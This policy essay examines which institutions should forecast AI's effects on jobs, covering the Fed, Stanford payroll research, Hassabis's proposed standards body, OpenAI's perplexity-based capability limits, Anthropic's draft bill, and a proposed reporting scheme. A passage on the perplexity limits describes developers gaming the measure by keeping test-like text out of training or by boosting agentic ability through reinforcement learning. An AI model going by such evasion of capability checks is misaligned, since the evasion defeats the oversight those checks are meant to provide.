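Central banks have more forecasters. The Federal Reserve employs hundreds of economists, has a legal duty to pursue maximum employment, and doesn't rely on Congress for its budget. Its economists have already studied AI's effects on the labor market. But its main tool is the interest rate, which can't retrain displaced workers, and it has no mandate to study whether chatbots make people lonely.

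Neither kind of body is safe from political pressure. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, and later that month he tried to remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. Economists responded with *An Open Letter from Economists in Support of Governor Lisa Cook*, arguing that countries with more independent central banks do better economically. After these events, a government statistician might hesitate to publish a forecast of mass layoffs before an election.

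Independent forecasters can also be badly wrong. In June 2021, the median forecast among Federal Reserve policymakers was 2.1% inflation in 2022, and actual inflation was more than 5%. But the policymakers had published a number and a date, which most AI executives have not done, so everyone could see the error.

### University economists and their appeal

University researchers can do some of this work without waiting for a government. Erik Brynjolfsson's group at Stanford uses records from the payroll company ADP to track 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations, almost in real time. In August 2026 the group found no widespread displacement, but the employment gap among young workers that it associates with AI had widened from 13% to 19% in a year, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

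ADP shares these records voluntarily and could stop. Payroll records also don't show which employers use AI, so researchers classify occupations by how exposed to AI they seem to be. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compared five measures of exposure and found that they disagreed most about the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketing and tax preparation (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We are driving in the fog’*). Two of the five use records of what people do with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, so even university research depends partly on what AI companies release.

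On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, issued a four-sentence statement, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced in *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and called for research and new institutions. Daron Acemoglu, a prominent skeptic of large claims about AI and productivity, signed alongside Brynjolfsson, who had disagreed with many of Acemoglu's projections.

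The statement is good evidence that economists of very different views think the subject is urgent. But it gives no probabilities and proposes no policy. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed it, thought it too weak because it gave governments no principle to pursue. Economists may not agree on enough to make a stronger statement. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

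The appeal also had close links to the companies. Two of its four organizers were Anthropic's Anton Korinek and the former OpenAI economist Tom Cunningham. The signatories included OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, according to Le360's *Nobel laureates among 200 experts calling for urgent action*. Their names made the appeal harder to dismiss as an attack on the industry. However, Friar was unlikely to sign an appeal demanding that OpenAI hand over its data.

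### A standards body that the industry pays for

In July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body to test frontier models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is funded by brokers' fees and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

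Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The testing body would choose the benchmarks used to determine which models count as frontier. It would write its first tests in consultation with developers and later create secret ones of its own. The industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts.

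In *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers writes that Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed Hassabis’ idea for AI standards. Established developers would gain official approval and influence over the early tests. They might also gain protection from foreign or open models whose makers couldn't or wouldn't go through the process. But the plan exempts models below the frontier, so it would not burden most startups.

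A levy on the industry is a reasonable way to pay for testing, provided the companies don't control the body that spends it. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, needs the Securities and Exchange Commission's approval for its rules, but no American agency has comparable authority over AI yet. Even with such supervision, FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, partly because he committed it through an advisory business they had no authority to inspect.

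The body Hassabis proposes could have a similar blind spot, because its tests would cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception. He doesn't present it as a plan for the economy, and he writes that the economic and philosophical questions "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body by September. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing won't change companies' behavior unless someone requires them to fix what the testers find.

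### Limits measured by perplexity

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones, so lower is better.

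Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it changes smoothly as models improve, whereas a model can suddenly master a benchmark. But the result depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 40 bits. If one divides the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their perplexities are 2^(40/25), or about 3, and 2^(40/20), or 4. Measuring the error per character would solve that problem.

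Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI used its own code for the figures it published in November. Under a limit, a developer would benefit from looking less capable, which it could do by leaving text like the test passages out of its training data. Whoever chose the passages would therefore need to keep them secret from every developer, including OpenAI.

Four days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thought a limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning (training by reward). Such training can make a model a much better agent without improving its ability to predict text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models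 became more dangerous.

Kaplan's objections are convincing whatever his motives, but he isn't a neutral judge of a limit that would bind Anthropic. A common limit would help whichever developer was about to fall behind. That might be OpenAI, whose revenue is flattening, although the limit would restrain its best models too. Since both companies have a stake in the limit, neither should choose the measure. In any case, the limit would do little to protect claims handlers, because a model well below it could still process claims.

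### Anthropic's draft law

Anthropic has even drafted a bill, which it had been circulating confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on October 16. The bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

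A judge would decide what counted as imminent, but the government would have to prove its case with evidence that mostly belongs to the developer, which would help every developer, including Anthropic. There is a good argument for involving a court, because officials can misuse a power to block products. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the government improvised restrictions twice that summer, first on Anthropic's models and then on OpenAI's. A compromise would let the government pause a release for a few weeks on weaker evidence but require a court's approval to extend the pause. Job losses would not count as imminent catastrophe under either version.

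### The case against public bodies

Developers can fairly reply that public bodies would do worse. At the current pace of AI, an 18-month study could be out of date by the time it was published. The UN's panel found that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and governments can rarely match developers' pay. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a government can hire capable testers, but the institute still relies on developers for access to unreleased models.

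Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a partial answer in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think human and organizational change will do more to set the pace of its effects. If they are right, a jobs forecast depends more on knowing how employers such as insurers reorganize than on having an up-to-date estimate of what models can do. Public bodies can study insurers at least as well as AI companies can. The argument would be weaker if AI agents could take over a claims handler's job without any reorganization.

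Kapoor and colleagues also urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. Resilience makes accurate forecasts less important. For example, a state could pass a law now that extends unemployment benefits whenever unemployment passes 6%. The law would cost little if Anthropic's economist is right that AI won't noticeably raise unemployment soon, and it would extend benefits without another vote if his chief executive's warnings prove correct. But it wouldn't help graduates who can't find a first job, because unemployment insurance generally requires previous work.

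### Who should do what

A sensible arrangement would combine the companies' knowledge with the public bodies' authority, without letting the companies write the forecast.

1. **Developers supply data.** Every quarter they tell a statistical agency how much each industry uses their models, for what kinds of work, and which businesses use them most. They also give forecasters confidential test results and expected prices for unreleased models.
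2. **Outside evaluators check the data.** They compare a random sample of each report with the developer's internal records.
3. **The statistical agency measures effects.** It links the reports to payroll records that include occupations.
4. **A congressional technology office makes the official forecast.** It publishes probabilities twice a year. At least two university groups get the same data and publish rival forecasts, and someone else scores them all.
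5. **Congress decides what to do.** The responsible committees must hold a hearing on each forecast within 90 days.

Developers could publish their own forecasts and criticize the official forecast, but they could not edit or delay it. Research groups inside the companies, such as the Anthropic Institute, would still be useful as competing forecasters.

Companies should be legally required to supply the data. Partnership on AI's *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* praises Anthropic for publishing figures on how people use Claude, but describes such sharing as the exception. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a system for reporting harm after a model's release, which would record injuries that usage statistics miss. The law could address companies' likely objection that the data is secret, since federal statisticians already collect confidential business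 data and can go to prison for disclosing it.

For example, suppose there are 300,000 claims handlers, half of them at insurers that use AI heavily. The agency finds that those insurers have cut 8% of their handlers, while similar insurers that don't use AI have cut none. It concludes that AI has eliminated 12,000 jobs. The forecasters then estimate how many more insurers will adopt AI and how soon, and Congress decides whether to pay for retraining.

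The arrangement could fail at the first step without anyone lying. Suppose the developers leave out sales through cloud companies, which they already count differently in their revenue, and half the heavy users buy that way. The agency would then count those insurers as nonusers. A third of the handlers in its comparison group would work at insurers that had cut 8% of theirs, so the measured effect would fall to about 5.3%. It would apply that figure to only 75,000 handlers and report 4,000 lost jobs, a third of the true number. The agency should write the definitions, and the evaluators should check for missing customers as well as wrong figures.

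The developers' reports would miss some use. An insurer can download an open model, perhaps a Chinese one, and run it on its own computers without the developer knowing. The agency would have to ask employers directly, and some would answer carelessly or not at all.

Political failure is even more likely. Congress might never fund the office, or might fund it so poorly that most of its staff are employees temporarily lent by the companies. A president could dismiss the head of the statistical agency over an unwelcome number. The rival university forecasts would give some protection, because three estimates are harder for a government to suppress than one, but only if the law guaranteed the universities continued access to the data.

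Even a well-funded office with good data could publish an accurate forecast that nobody uses. A compulsory hearing would at least present the forecast to the people who can act on it, but it couldn't make them decide who should pay. The new office should answer questions from any member of Congress, including those in the minority, so that more members have a reason to keep it open. In 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment had mainly its board and a few committee chairs with a reason to keep it open.
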